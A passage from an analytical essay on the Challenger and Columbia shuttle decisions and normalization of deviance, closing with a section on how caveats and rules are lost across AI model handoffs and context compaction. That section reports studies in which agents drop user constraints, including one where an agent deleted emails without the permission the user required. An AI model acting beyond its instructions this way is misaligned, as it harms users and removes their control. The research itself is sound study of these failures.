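Boisjoly complained more specifically that the burden of proof had been reversed. In a normal review the engineers had to show that the hardware was ready, but this time, he said, they had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund, who had changed his vote, agreed. He testified that "the roles kind of switched", and that he realised it only several days later. His testimony is especially valuable because it reflects badly on him.

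The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later wrote that the Commission had found NASA requiring a contractor to prove that it was unsafe to launch. This is slightly misleading, because the Commission's finding concerned the ice and another contractor, Rockwell, which built the orbiter. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell's managers told NASA that they could not assure it that flying was safe, since they could not predict where the ice would go. John Peller, a Rockwell vice president, recalled telling NASA "we cannot prove it is safe", and added that proving safety was normally his company's job. The Commission thought that Rockwell had been ambiguous and that the ice had not caused the accident. Still, Peller, Boisjoly and Lund, who came from two companies, testified to the same reversal in discussions held within about twelve hours of each other.

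Others on the teleconference disagreed. Brian Russell of Thiokol said the meeting had seemed to him very much like a Flight Readiness Review. Hardy said nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Robison and colleagues quote both men, and reply that anyone who thought the flight was ready must have presumed it would succeed unless the engineers could show it would fail.

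Both sides could have been describing the call accurately. NASA had certified Challenger as ready on 15 January. Before that review, a gap in the evidence was, at least in principle, a reason to hold the launch. By 27 January the countdown was under way, and stopping it required a reason. The burden of proof could shift without anyone announcing a new rule. This supports Vaughan's argument that the decision did not require a villain, but it also means that the usual procedure was weakest when new information arrived late.

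### Conformity and the men who resisted

When Vaughan put together the accounts of all 34 participants in the launch decision, she found that the three factors she had used to explain the earlier flights explained this one too. This surprised her, because she had expected her chapter on the decision to describe a mistake. She concluded that "it was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster." People treated the cold as one more anomaly to analyse and accept, and although the discussion was heated, she considered the outcome a joint effort that expanded the limits of acceptable risk one last time.

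Much of the testimony supports Vaughan. Marshall's managers demanded numbers, as they would have in any review, and Boisjoly had none. According to Meiksins, the engineers could not mount an effective formal challenge to the belief that the joint was safe because they lacked hard data. Hardy would not overrule the contractor, Mulloy followed the chain of command as he understood it, and Boisjoly respected the managers' right to decide.

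Vaughan pointed out that 15 working engineers were on the line, and that only the seven the Commission called had opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the Utah room had spoken in favour of launching, but acknowledged that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision. Both accounts can be true if those colleagues agreed with the managers and kept quiet.

Accounts also differ on how many people actively resisted. *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) reports that Boisjoly and four other engineers argued against the launch late into the night. Boisjoly himself recalled in 1986 that only he and Thompson had kept up a vigorous fight during the caucus. The record therefore rules out a united body of engineers fighting to the end, but it supports Boisjoly's claim that, as far as he knew, Thiokol's first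 recommendation was unanimous.

Vaughan reports that Boisjoly objected in anger that she made the participants "sound like puppets", because he felt her explanation had stripped him of his ability to act. He had a point, because he and Thompson did try to break out of the routine. When the charts failed to convince the others, one drew a sketch and the other brought out photographs. Vaughan can explain why they lacked numbers that would have been convincing, and perhaps why they stopped when they did. Her three factors don't explain why these two kept going when most of the others, with the same training and employer, fell silent.

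### Culture and power

Scholars usually credit the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex technologies, with the objection that Vaughan attributes to culture what should be attributed to power. On this view, shared beliefs mattered less than who in the dispute had the power to decide.

The caucus is the best evidence for the objection. The engineers who knew the seals best opposed the launch, and four senior managers then decided without them. The managers depended on NASA, their customer, which had just reacted badly to their advice. Meiksins thought NASA's aggressive reaction pointed to the influence of hierarchy between organisations. He added that engineers who are used to balancing technical and political pressures are less likely to voice a safety concern unambiguously. *O-rings and production pressure (2019)*, an essay on McDonald's memoir *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*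 (2009), also reaches a somewhat different understanding of the decision from the one in Vaughan's book.

Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its first answer, because Hardy had said on an open line that he would not launch against its advice. Mason denied that Marshall's comments had much effect on him, but Lund said that Hardy's remark "made me ponder of what I'd missed". The astonishment of an important customer made Lund doubt his own opinion, which an order would not have done.

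Vaughan includes respect for rank among the habits that make up the culture of production, but describing it as a habit everyone shared draws attention away from the people who benefit from it. Her emphasis on shared belief is well supported for the earlier flights. It doesn't fully explain the decision on the last night, because Thiokol's engineers would almost certainly have delayed the launch if they had had the final word.

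### Could they have read the danger in the data?

Boisjoly lost the argument partly because gas had also got past the rings on a flight in October 1985, at 75°F, so cold did not seem to be the cause. The Presidential Commission later printed two plots that show the flaw in this reasoning. The first includes only the flights with damaged rings, and the damage is spread over warm and cold launches with no obvious pattern. The second adds the undamaged flights, which include nearly all the warm ones, and shows that damage was more common on cold launches.

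The damage record gives the same result in numbers. NASA recovered the boosters from 23 flights before Challenger:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Damage in either kind of joint | Damage in a field joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Above 65°F | 19 | 10 | 3 |

Field joints, the kind that failed on Challenger, suffered damage on three of the four cold flights and three of the 19 warm ones. Looking only at the six damaged flights, three cold and three warm, would suggest that temperature made no difference. The October flight was evidence that a joint could leak in mild weather, but it was an exception among the warm flights.

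The pattern is strong but not conclusive. If temperature had no effect, at least three of the six flights with field-joint damage would still fall among the four coldest about 4 percent of the time. If damage to nozzle joints is also counted, the chance on the same assumption that all four of the coldest flights would be damaged is about 11 percent. Much of the nozzle-joint damage had other causes, including the leak check, so counting it makes any effect of cold harder to see.

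The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley made a fuller analysis in 1989. They fitted models to the 23 flights and found strong evidence that temperature affected damage to the rings. They estimated that launching at 31°F, their figure for the temperature at launch, carried at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic field joint failure, and that waiting until 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent. Even the lower figure was twice the 1 in 100 that Feynman reported as the working engineers' estimate for losing a shuttle from any cause. The estimate for 31°F is less certain, because the models had to extend the trend 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F.

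A University of Waterloo teaching sheet uses their article to show the consequences of judging a trend from part of the data. The lesson is sound, but Thiokol's charts that night included neither plot.

### The argument over the charts

Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, blamed the engineers. He argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that they had the right theory but failed to show the evidence for it. None of the 13 charts he counted compared temperature with damage for all the flights. They left out 92 percent of the launch temperatures and every flight without damage. The charts that did mention temperature compared only the January and October 1985 launches, which invited the objection that gas had got past the O-rings on both.

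Tufte drew the plot he thought the engineers should have shown. He scored each flight by the number and severity of its incidents of erosion, heating and leaks. The January 1985 flight scored 11 and the October flight 4. With the right plot or table, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". He called the engineers' shortcoming an "overriding intellectual failure".

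Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn the plot. The engineers had calculated ring temperatures for only the two flights they showed. In September 1985 Boisjoly listed data that might help find the cause of the damage, including the air temperature at each launch, but he received none of it. This answers the most serious part of Tufte's accusation, because he wrote as though the engineers had the numbers and neglected them.

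NASA's records were probably not hard to find, since a Thiokol colleague of McDonald's had obtained that day's temperature history from Kennedy by phone. But converting past weather into ring temperatures took calculation, and the engineers had about six hours to prepare their whole case. The better time to make the plot was between September, when the engineers had asked for the data, and January.

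Their second reply is that Tufte measured the wrong thing. The engineers mainly feared that an O-ring would fail to seal, and Tufte's score adds erosion to leakage, which hides the difference between a slightly worn seal and one that let gas through. They point out that the soot from the October flight was light grey and covered 30 to 40 degrees of the joint, while January's was black and covered up to 110 degrees. Leakage was therefore the right subject, though the engineers could have shown much more clearly how its severity differed between the two flights.

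A third objection, that Tufte mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures, is weaker. The Commission published its list of launch temperatures as joint temperatures, and Tufte labelled his axis the same way. Robison and colleagues also wrongly assign the nozzle ring that never sealed to October 1985, when it came from the April flight, and count seven troubled flights, while the Commission's damage record shows 14.

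They concede that two flights do not make a trend and that the engineers suspected a link with cold but did not know there was one. But they argue that engineers who are uncertain should avoid unusual risks, which in this case meant not flying far outside their experience.

A plot of all the flights would have weakened the objection about the October launch and given Marshall's managers something like the number they had asked Boisjoly for. Tufte's confidence that the plot would have stopped the launch goes beyond the evidence. The managers already had test results showing that cold rings spring back slowly, a physical explanation, and evidence of a serious leak on the coldest flight, and they had judged all this inconclusive.

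Boisjoly and Lund described a demand to prove that the joint would fail. No plot could have done that, because by the estimate of 13 percent, the joint had up to an 87 percent chance of holding. Feynman made a similar point to Boisjoly at the hearings. Five of the six field joints on Challenger's boosters held on the day the shuttle was destroyed.

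## Whether Columbia confirms Vaughan's theory

Vaughan ended *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996 with a warning that cost and schedule were taking priority at NASA, as they had before Challenger. In 2003, foam from the External Tank broke Columbia's wing, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later documented the trend she had warned about. It found that over a decade the shuttle program had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power, and that NASA had cut the workforce and given contractors more of the safety work while the shuttle had to fly on time to build the International Space Station.

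Vaughan had predicted the conditions for an accident, but a shuttle could have failed under those conditions for an unrelated reason. A better test of her theory is whether NASA came to accept falling foam the way it had accepted damaged O-rings.

### Twenty years of falling foam

NASA's original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew. The orbiter's heat shield only had to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a US penny dropped from a foot. On the first shuttle flight, in April 1981, debris did so much damage that workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing Columbia to fly if they had known what the tank would shed.

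The foam kept coming off. Photographs show it on 65 of the 79 flights for which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had pictures, and orbiters returned with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of hand-shaped foam where struts joined the orbiter to the tank. That ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent. These are the six losses before Columbia's last flight:

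| Launch date | Foam lost from the left ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Closed after repairs to the orbiter |
| 9 January 1990 | Edge of a hole up to 28 inches wide | Closed; engineers made vent holes in nearby foam |
| 25 June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Closed by one office as an "accepted flight risk" and by another as no safety issue |
| 22 October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Nobody noticed until 2003 |
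| 4 March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Nobody noticed until 2003 |
| 7 October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Assigned as an "action" |

In 1983 NASA closed the foam problem by repairing the orbiter, and its review papers did not mention correcting the cause. The two answers in 1992 contradicted each other, because one called foam loss an accepted risk, which is still a threat, and the other called it "no safety-of-flight issue", which means there is no threat. By 1993 NASA was closing foam losses as "in-family", its label for a problem that it had met before, analysed and understood. NASA had met this problem before, but the board found large gaps in the agency's understanding of why foam came off.

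NASA did sometimes treat debris as serious. In December 1988 material from a booster's nose cap hit Atlantis, and Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage in orbit with a camera on the robotic arm. The debris had knocked off a whole tile, and the commander, Robert Gibson, believed that only a thick aluminium plate beneath it had prevented a possible burn-through. After a 1997 flight with unusually heavy damage, engineers spent nine missions trying to fix the foam. They closed the problem when foam loss fell to an "acceptable level", which the board points out was only the level of earlier flights. NASA was judging the foam by past damage instead of the design requirement, as it had done with the O-rings.

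Vaughan and the board disagree about when NASA began treating foam damage as a maintenance problem. In *NASA Cultures*, a section of NASA's history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan writes that NASA had defined tile damage this way since the design stage, before the first launch. The board says that early engineers were extremely concerned about foam and that NASA first called it a "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair job between flights, in 1990. The difference matters because if foam damage had seemed normal from the start, there would have been no deviance to normalize. The written requirements and the engineers' reaction to the first flight favour the board's version, which also fits Vaughan's theory better.

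### An anomaly becomes an "action"

On 7 October 2002, a 240-cubic-inch piece of the ramp broke off as Atlantis climbed and tore a hole three inches deep in the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve it or show that it was harmless before the next launch. NASA declined at a meeting chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager. Dittemore instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

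Level I had done something similar in 1984, when it ordered a review of the booster seals but kept the order out of the flight review. Both times, NASA recorded a concern in a way that did not stop launches.

On 31 October Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for flying. According to his charts, foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights, the ramp's design had not changed, experienced workers had made it, and the chance of losing foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The design had in fact changed, and an unchanged chance of losing foam was not reassuring if that chance was one in ten. NASA's safety office at Headquarters estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp would stay intact, but its calculation left out three known losses and assumed that flights without pictures had lost nothing. The office should have challenged the project's reasoning,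 but it gave the project an estimate that understated the chance of losing foam about tenfold.

The schedule probably also influenced the decision. NASA had promised to launch a station module called Node 2 by 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Delaying the November flight beyond early December would also have kept the station's crew in orbit past a 180-day limit. Senior managers denied any undue pressure, but the board found that the evidence supported the employees who described such pressure. The evidence that the schedule affected this decision is circumstantial.

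The papers for Columbia's own Flight Readiness Review did not discuss the October loss. The rules required a discussion only of anomalies.

### Sixteen days in orbit

Analysts noticed the strike on 17 January 2003, the day after launch. One tracking camera had lost sight of Columbia, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. Bob Page, who chaired the photo analysis group, asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. He made the request to Wayne Hale, a program manager who knew how to obtain military images. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images and at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage.

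Senior managers had made up their minds by that afternoon, before anyone had analysed the strike. According to a log entry at 4:28 p.m., the contractors would not work on the problem over the holiday weekend, partly because the wing's carbon panels were so tough.

Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They estimated the size of the foam and put its speed at about 510 miles an hour, which later proved very accurate. To estimate the damage, they used Crater, an equation that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. Engineers had calibrated it mainly with pieces of around three cubic inches, and within that range it usually predicted more damage than occurred, so they called it conservative. Boeing's largest estimate for the foam was 640 times that size, and the board's best estimate was 400 times. Nobody knew how accurate Crater was at that scale, so its record of overestimating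 damage no longer justified confidence. In some cases it predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the engineers discounted that result, partly because they thought the equation exaggerated.

The engineers working on the problem became the Debris Assessment Team. Under NASA's procedures they should have formed a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a direct line to the program's managers. NASA never gave the group that status, so its only guidance was the date its results were due.

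Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, asked for pictures through his engineering managers, while another request reached the Defense Department. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, had NASA withdraw the Defense Department request after she found no manager with a formal requirement for the images. The engineers learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need". They wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but NASA expected them to know that before it would request any. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it.

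On 24 January the team briefed Don McCormack, a manager in the mission's support room, and he summarised its findings at Ham's meeting soon afterwards. He reported possible serious tile damage but no sign of a burn-through, and he mentioned uncertainty about the foam's size and where it had hit. He did not tell the meeting that Crater had never been tested on anything near that size, although the team's charts had acknowledged this. The warning would have undermined the conclusion, and McCormack had no apparent wish to hide it, so its omission is as clear an example of structural secrecy as any in the Challenger record.

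Ham's emails are harder to fit into the theory. On 21 January she reread the October charts that had justified flying with foam loss, and she wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Most of her questions about foam concerned the next flight, which would need a new rationale. Having seen how weak the argument was, she could have asked whether its conclusion was also wrong. She apparently still believed that foam could not destroy an orbiter, so the email is poor evidence that she knowingly gambled with the crew. It does show that someone can reject the argument for an accepted belief and still hold the belief.

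### How closely the accidents match

Vaughan finds the same three causes in both accidents: decisions that made damage seem normal, the culture of production, and structural secrecy. In both cases, managers responsible for schedule as well as safety repeated the old definition of the risk when engineers raised concerns. Engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe but lacked the numbers to persuade anyone, and they eventually fell silent. Nobody had invited safety staff to the Challenger teleconference, and those at Ham's meeting raised no objections.

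She also lists differences, and the board's account adds others:

| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | One evening | About two weeks |
| People who knew | 34 on a conference call | Staff across NASA, who had video of the strike |
| Earlier warnings on paper | Years of memos from engineers | No comparable record |
| Procedure | Managers followed the formal review | Managers relied on an informal chain of command |
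| Engineers' evidence | Tests on cold O-rings | No pictures of the wing |

The extra time supports Vaughan's theory. Haste might excuse a bad decision on the eve of a launch, but Columbia's managers had days to ask for a photograph and didn't because they believed foam was harmless.

The thin engineering record on foam is a bigger problem for Vaughan's account. She had answered Feynman's Russian roulette comparison by pointing to NASA's engineering analysis of the O-rings, and she says engineers calculated a safety margin for the foam too. But the board found that NASA's assessments of foam lacked thorough engineering support and that managers used past success to justify the October decision "with no engineering analysis". The foam record has no equivalent of Thiokol's calculated limit of 0.090 inches. Feynman's comparison therefore fits Columbia better than Challenger.

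The two accidents also differ in whether people followed the rules. Vaughan's most surprising claim about Challenger was that people caused the disaster by conforming. But the Columbia board's first finding on foam was that NASA had not followed its own requirements, and it blamed decision-making "outside the organization's rules". Vaughan recognises this difference, writing that managers blocked the engineers' requests for images for not following protocol while they themselves relied on one influential person's opinion. She is right that hierarchy mattered in both cases, but Columbia's managers applied rules to other people that they did not apply to themselves. The critics who thought she had underrated power in the Challenger decision could reasonably cite Columbia.

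### The board's diagnosis and remedies

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident as the External Tank foam". It traced the accident to the compromises that had won approval for the shuttle and to years of tight budgets and schedule pressure. It also blamed NASA for repeatedly calling the shuttle operational, relying on past success instead of testing, and allowing barriers to keep safety information and dissent from reaching managers.

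The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main remedy was an independent technical authority, funded by Headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would own the technical standards, grant every waiver and decide what counted as an anomaly. The last power addressed a weakness from October 2002, when the managers who needed the next launch also decided how to classify the foam loss. But the authority would help only if its engineers judged risks independently of the accepted view, which Thiokol's engineers had not done.

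The board also wanted the Headquarters safety office to have direct authority over safety staff at every centre. The Challenger commission had recommended this in 1986, but NASA left each centre's safety staff reporting to that centre's director. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that the centres' safety offices still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. A task force in 2002 proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could stop any flight.

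Vaughan blames the failure of the earlier reforms largely on their design. She argues that the Challenger commission treated schedule pressure as NASA's own doing and so left out the White House and Congress, which set the budget. She considers NASA's failure to implement the safety office properly a second cause. A simpler explanation, that the commission proposed a sensible remedy and NASA carried out only part of it, fits the facts almost as well. Since nobody tried the complete remedy before Columbia, we can't tell from the accident whether it would have worked.

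### How much the board's agreement is worth

The board's report applies "normalization of deviance" to the foam and credits Vaughan with the idea, but it isn't independent confirmation of her theory because she helped produce it. A note in *NASA Cultures* says that she largely wrote chapter 8, which compares the two accidents. She had also testified to the board, and the volume says that the report gave social causes equal weight with technical ones partly at her urging. *Columbia Magazine* says that she was asked to sit on the board, though the history volume describes her as a member of its staff.

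Stronger support comes from documents written before Columbia broke up, including the October charts, the log entry of 17 January and Ham's emails. Vaughan had no part in producing them, and a reader who had never heard of her could see in them that people expected safety because of past success.

An earlier review is better evidence still. In 1999, four years before the accident, NASA set up the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team after several close calls. According to the board, the team found that the program was wrongly using previous success to justify greater risk and that pressure to cut costs was eroding its ability to manage risk. The team did not single out foam as the threat that would destroy a shuttle, and outside experts did not all agree. In 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had concluded that a new contract streamlining shuttle operations had not created unacceptable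 risks.

### The anomalies that did no harm

Vaughan chose Challenger because it ended in disaster, and Columbia became a second case for the same reason. Both disasters followed normalized damage, but to judge how dangerous normalization is, we would also need to know how often NASA accepted a departure from its design and nothing bad followed.

NASA must have accepted anomalies very often. Vaughan writes that many parts behaved unexpectedly on every shuttle mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had granted waivers for more than 3,000 of the roughly 4,200 parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. That figure is only a rough guide, because a waiver records a known weakness, which may not have caused an anomaly. Still, only two of the many problems NASA accepted led to disaster, so an observer who raised the alarm at each one would nearly always have been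 wrong about the next flight.

As with the O-rings, a run of safe flights is weak evidence of safety. One of the seven known losses of ramp foam was fatal. Even if each loss had a one in seven chance of causing a disaster, the chance of getting through the first six without a disaster was about 40 percent. The 1988 near miss also counts as a safe flight in any list of outcomes.

The board concluded that uneven photography probably explained why five of the seven recorded foam losses were on Columbia, which had looked like a pattern that NASA should have spotted. Pictures of the ramp existed for 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but only 14 of Discovery's 30.

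Expert analysis did not make the danger obvious either. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. They attributed some 40 percent of that risk to debris, or about 1 in 2,500 per flight. Their study covered the tiles and not the carbon panels on the wing's edge, so NASA could not have learned from it about the damage that destroyed Columbia. But a manager who thought foam was a small risk could have cited some credible analysis.

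Vaughan's theory predicts which problems an organisation will normalize. She notes that NASA stopped flying to repair clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Someone could check this by taking every anomaly that NASA closed over a period, rating the reasons for closing each one before looking at the outcomes, and seeing whether those closed on the basis of past success turned out worse. Without such a study, her theory is better supported as an account of how people come to accept a risk than as a way to predict which accepted risks will be fatal.

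### A dispute before the outcome was known

NASA's plan to send astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II offered a rare chance to see the argument made before the flight. The crew capsule, Orion, has a heat shield made of Avcoat, a material that is supposed to wear away evenly as it heats. After the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, NASA found that charred material had broken off the shield in more than 100 places (David, *The Artemis 1 moon mission had a heat shield issue*). Investigators concluded that the Avcoat was not porous enough to let gas escape, so gas had built up inside it and cracked the outer layer.

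The shield for Artemis II was nearly identical and already installed. According to CBS News' *As Artemis II heads back to Earth, crew stakes their lives*, replacing it would have delayed the mission by 18 months or more. NASA kept it and planned a shorter return path. Artemis I had dipped into the atmosphere, skipped back out and entered again, and NASA blamed the damage on conditions during that manoeuvre.

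Charles Camarda, a heat-shield researcher who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, thought this reckless. In Camarda (2026), *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, written after a meeting at NASA Headquarters on 8 January, he says NASA was using "the same flawed thinking" as before both shuttle accidents, and he cites Vaughan on engineers' subservience to program managers. He reports that the new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, opened the meeting by declaring the decision final. He also objects that engineers calibrated their cracking model on samples four to six inches wide and then applied it to a shield 16.5 feet across. He compares this with NASA's use of Crater, though he says NASA extrapolated from that tool by a factor of 6,000, while the board's figure was 400.

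Others who knew the problem well disagreed. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent review team, called Orion's "a deviant heat shield" and said that NASA would not have chosen to give it to a crew. But he told Wattles (2026) in *Artemis II’s return to Earth will test Orion’s biggest flaw* that he believed NASA understood the problem and had done its job. Pam Melroy, who oversaw the investigation as NASA's deputy administrator, acknowledged that program managers sometimes have to trade off cost, schedule and performance.

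Camarda predicted that changing the path "would do little" to prevent the damage, and the flight could test this. He said that 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces had come off Artemis I during the first burst of heating, before the skip. If the new path had prevented only the later losses, the number of damaged spots would have fallen from 103 on Artemis I to between 41 and 46.

The crew landed safely on 10 April 2026. In October NASA (2026) reported nine spots of lost char, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and said that the shield had performed as expected. OKDiario's *Del 103 al 9* (2026) adds that Joseph Ferguson of NASA's Ames Research Center and 28 co-authors described a significant reduction at a specialist workshop in September. NASA made the count itself and was a party to the dispute. Camarda's percentages also covered only the larger pieces. Even so, nine is so far below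 41 that his prediction about the flight path was almost certainly wrong.

The safe landing by itself would prove little. The fall in damage is much better evidence, because NASA had identified what it thought was the cause, changed that condition and got the improvement it expected. NASA never managed that with the foam. The result doesn't resolve Camarda's complaints about how NASA made the decision, and it doesn't show that the cracking model could predict every kind of failure.

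Some features of Artemis II resemble Vaughan's culture of production. The shield was already installed, and replacing it would have taken more than a year. The flight went well even so. However, Artemis II is a weak test of normalization itself, because Olivas clearly still saw a departure from the design when he backed the flight. NASA had also run more than 100 tests and ordered a different shield for later missions. OKDiario reports that the Artemis III shield, made of more porous Avcoat, is already in place. Normalization would have looked more like NASA keeping the old material and clearing the next crew because nine spots were within past experience.

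## How warnings can be lost between model calls

Vaughan traced structural secrecy at NASA to divided work, condensed reports and checkers who relied on the people they were checking. An AI pipeline can have the same arrangements even with no person involved. One model call may receive only a fragment of the evidence, another may omit a caveat from its summary, and a checking call may see only the report it is checking. Since 2025 researchers have measured how much information such systems lose.

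### Four handoffs

The software company from the earlier example uses a pipeline to decide whether to release a new version of its product. Several calls each read the test logs for one part of the product. Their output is handed off four times: to a call that summarises that part, then to one that merges the summaries, one that drafts a release brief, and one that recommends release or delay.

Suppose three of the log-reading calls each record a caveat: the new version sends the payment service twice as many requests at busy times, the company tested the payment service only under normal traffic, and the backup server was offline during the tests. Each caveat looks minor alone, but together they mean that payments could fail at the busiest hour with an untested backup. The final call can identify this risk only if it receives all three.

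If a caveat survives each handoff with probability p, it survives four with probability p⁴, and three caveats from separate calls all arrive with probability p¹²:

| Chance of surviving one handoff | One caveat arrives | All three arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 41% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 66% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 89% |

If each handoff lost one caveat in five, the final call would receive all three caveats for about one release in 15. For all three to arrive 95 percent of the time, each handoff would have to preserve each caveat about 99.6 percent of the time.

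These figures assume that a caveat's chance of surviving one handoff doesn't depend on what happened at the others, and that whether one caveat survives is unrelated to whether the other two do. Real pipelines will break both assumptions.

Some caveats are easier to keep than others. Suppose half have a 99 percent chance of surviving each handoff and the other half have a 61 percent chance. On average, 80 percent survive the first handoff. If every caveat had an 80 percent chance each time, about 41 percent would remain after four handoffs. In the mixed case about 55 percent remain, because the fragile caveats mostly disappear early and the rest are rarely lost.

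The three chains may also fail together, especially if the company uses the same model and instructions at every step. In the extreme case, the three caveats either all survive or are all lost. The final call then receives all three 41 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent if the chains fail independently. But it receives none of them 59 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent under independence, and when it receives none, nothing in its input prompts it to request more information.

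*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides a real curve to compare with the example. It covers agents, which are models that a program runs in a loop so they can use tools and work on a task for hours. When an agent's accumulated text reaches a set limit, the program has a model summarise it, deletes everything but the summary and continues from there. Researchers call this compaction. In one set of tasks, the agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access.

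On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. If every compaction had lost rules at the same rate as the first, almost nothing would have been left after ten. About one rule remained, so each later summary must have kept, on average, roughly 93 percent of the rules still present in the one before it. These averages combine very different models. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary on average and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. Few runs reached thirty compactions, so the averages don't give a reliable survival rate for any one model.

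### What summaries leave out

Information can change between calls even when the model isn't asked to shorten the text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 short texts from each of three collections and had another model check each factual claim against the original. One news item began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs wrote off a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it described a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a large rock.

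On news articles, Llama, the better of the two main models, lost accuracy at least four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. When two models shared a chain with four intermediate languages, the accuracy score fell to about 5 percent within ten rounds. Stricter instructions reduced the loss, as did a lower "temperature", the setting that controls randomness in a model's word choice. With almost no randomness, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, so a constant loss rate would be wrong here too. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment does show that a message can lose accuracy even when no one condenses it.

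Summarizing adds a choice about what to keep, and that choice favors some kinds of information over others. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions between users and an agent, and extracted 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 percent of them, close to the 0.8 in the example. But the summaries lost only 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, compared with 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. If four handoffs in a row lost information at these rates, 77 percent of the instructions about what to build would remain, compared with about 16 percent of those about what to leave alone.

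Like an instruction to leave something alone, a caveat can be dropped from a summary without stopping the work. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction that OpenAI's Codex tool gives a model before compaction. The instruction asks for constraints, progress, decisions and next steps, but ends by asking for a concise text that helps the next model "seamlessly continue the work". Salle and colleagues suspect that models keep what they need to continue a task but drop what they need to do it correctly. Their own instruction also asked for constraints, but the models dropped them. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) reports the same pattern in handoffs between agents, where the facts survive but the conditions on using them weaken or disappear.

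*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent still follows a user's instruction after its context has been compacted into a summary. The test followed up a complaint by an alignment director at Meta, whose agent had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. In the test, a user asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions.

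In a larger test, Wang and colleagues put one such instruction at the start of conversations about 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). On average, the summaries kept it only 17 percent of the time. This is far below the 81 percent in the coding sessions, probably because Wang and colleagues mostly used small open models and added instructions unrelated to the surrounding conversation. In conversations of 10,000 tokens, the best combination of model and conversation type reached about 90 percent. When they used 126 requirements that were already part of real coding tasks, no method kept more than 29 percent. The survival rate varies so much with the model, the length of the text and the kind of remark that 81 percent is not a good general estimate.

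A company that looks only at results could easily miss such losses. When Salle and colleagues forced compaction at several points, the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. The agents could reread their files to see how far they had got, but the rules had been only in the deleted text.

### When a requirement becomes a remark

A caveat can also remain in the text but lose its force. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up office tasks in which an action was allowed only after a requirement had been met. In one, a company wanted to send out a summary containing non-public information, but its security team had not approved the release. One model call reviewed the full record and identified the obstacle, a second wrote a handoff, and a third chose an action without access to the full policy.

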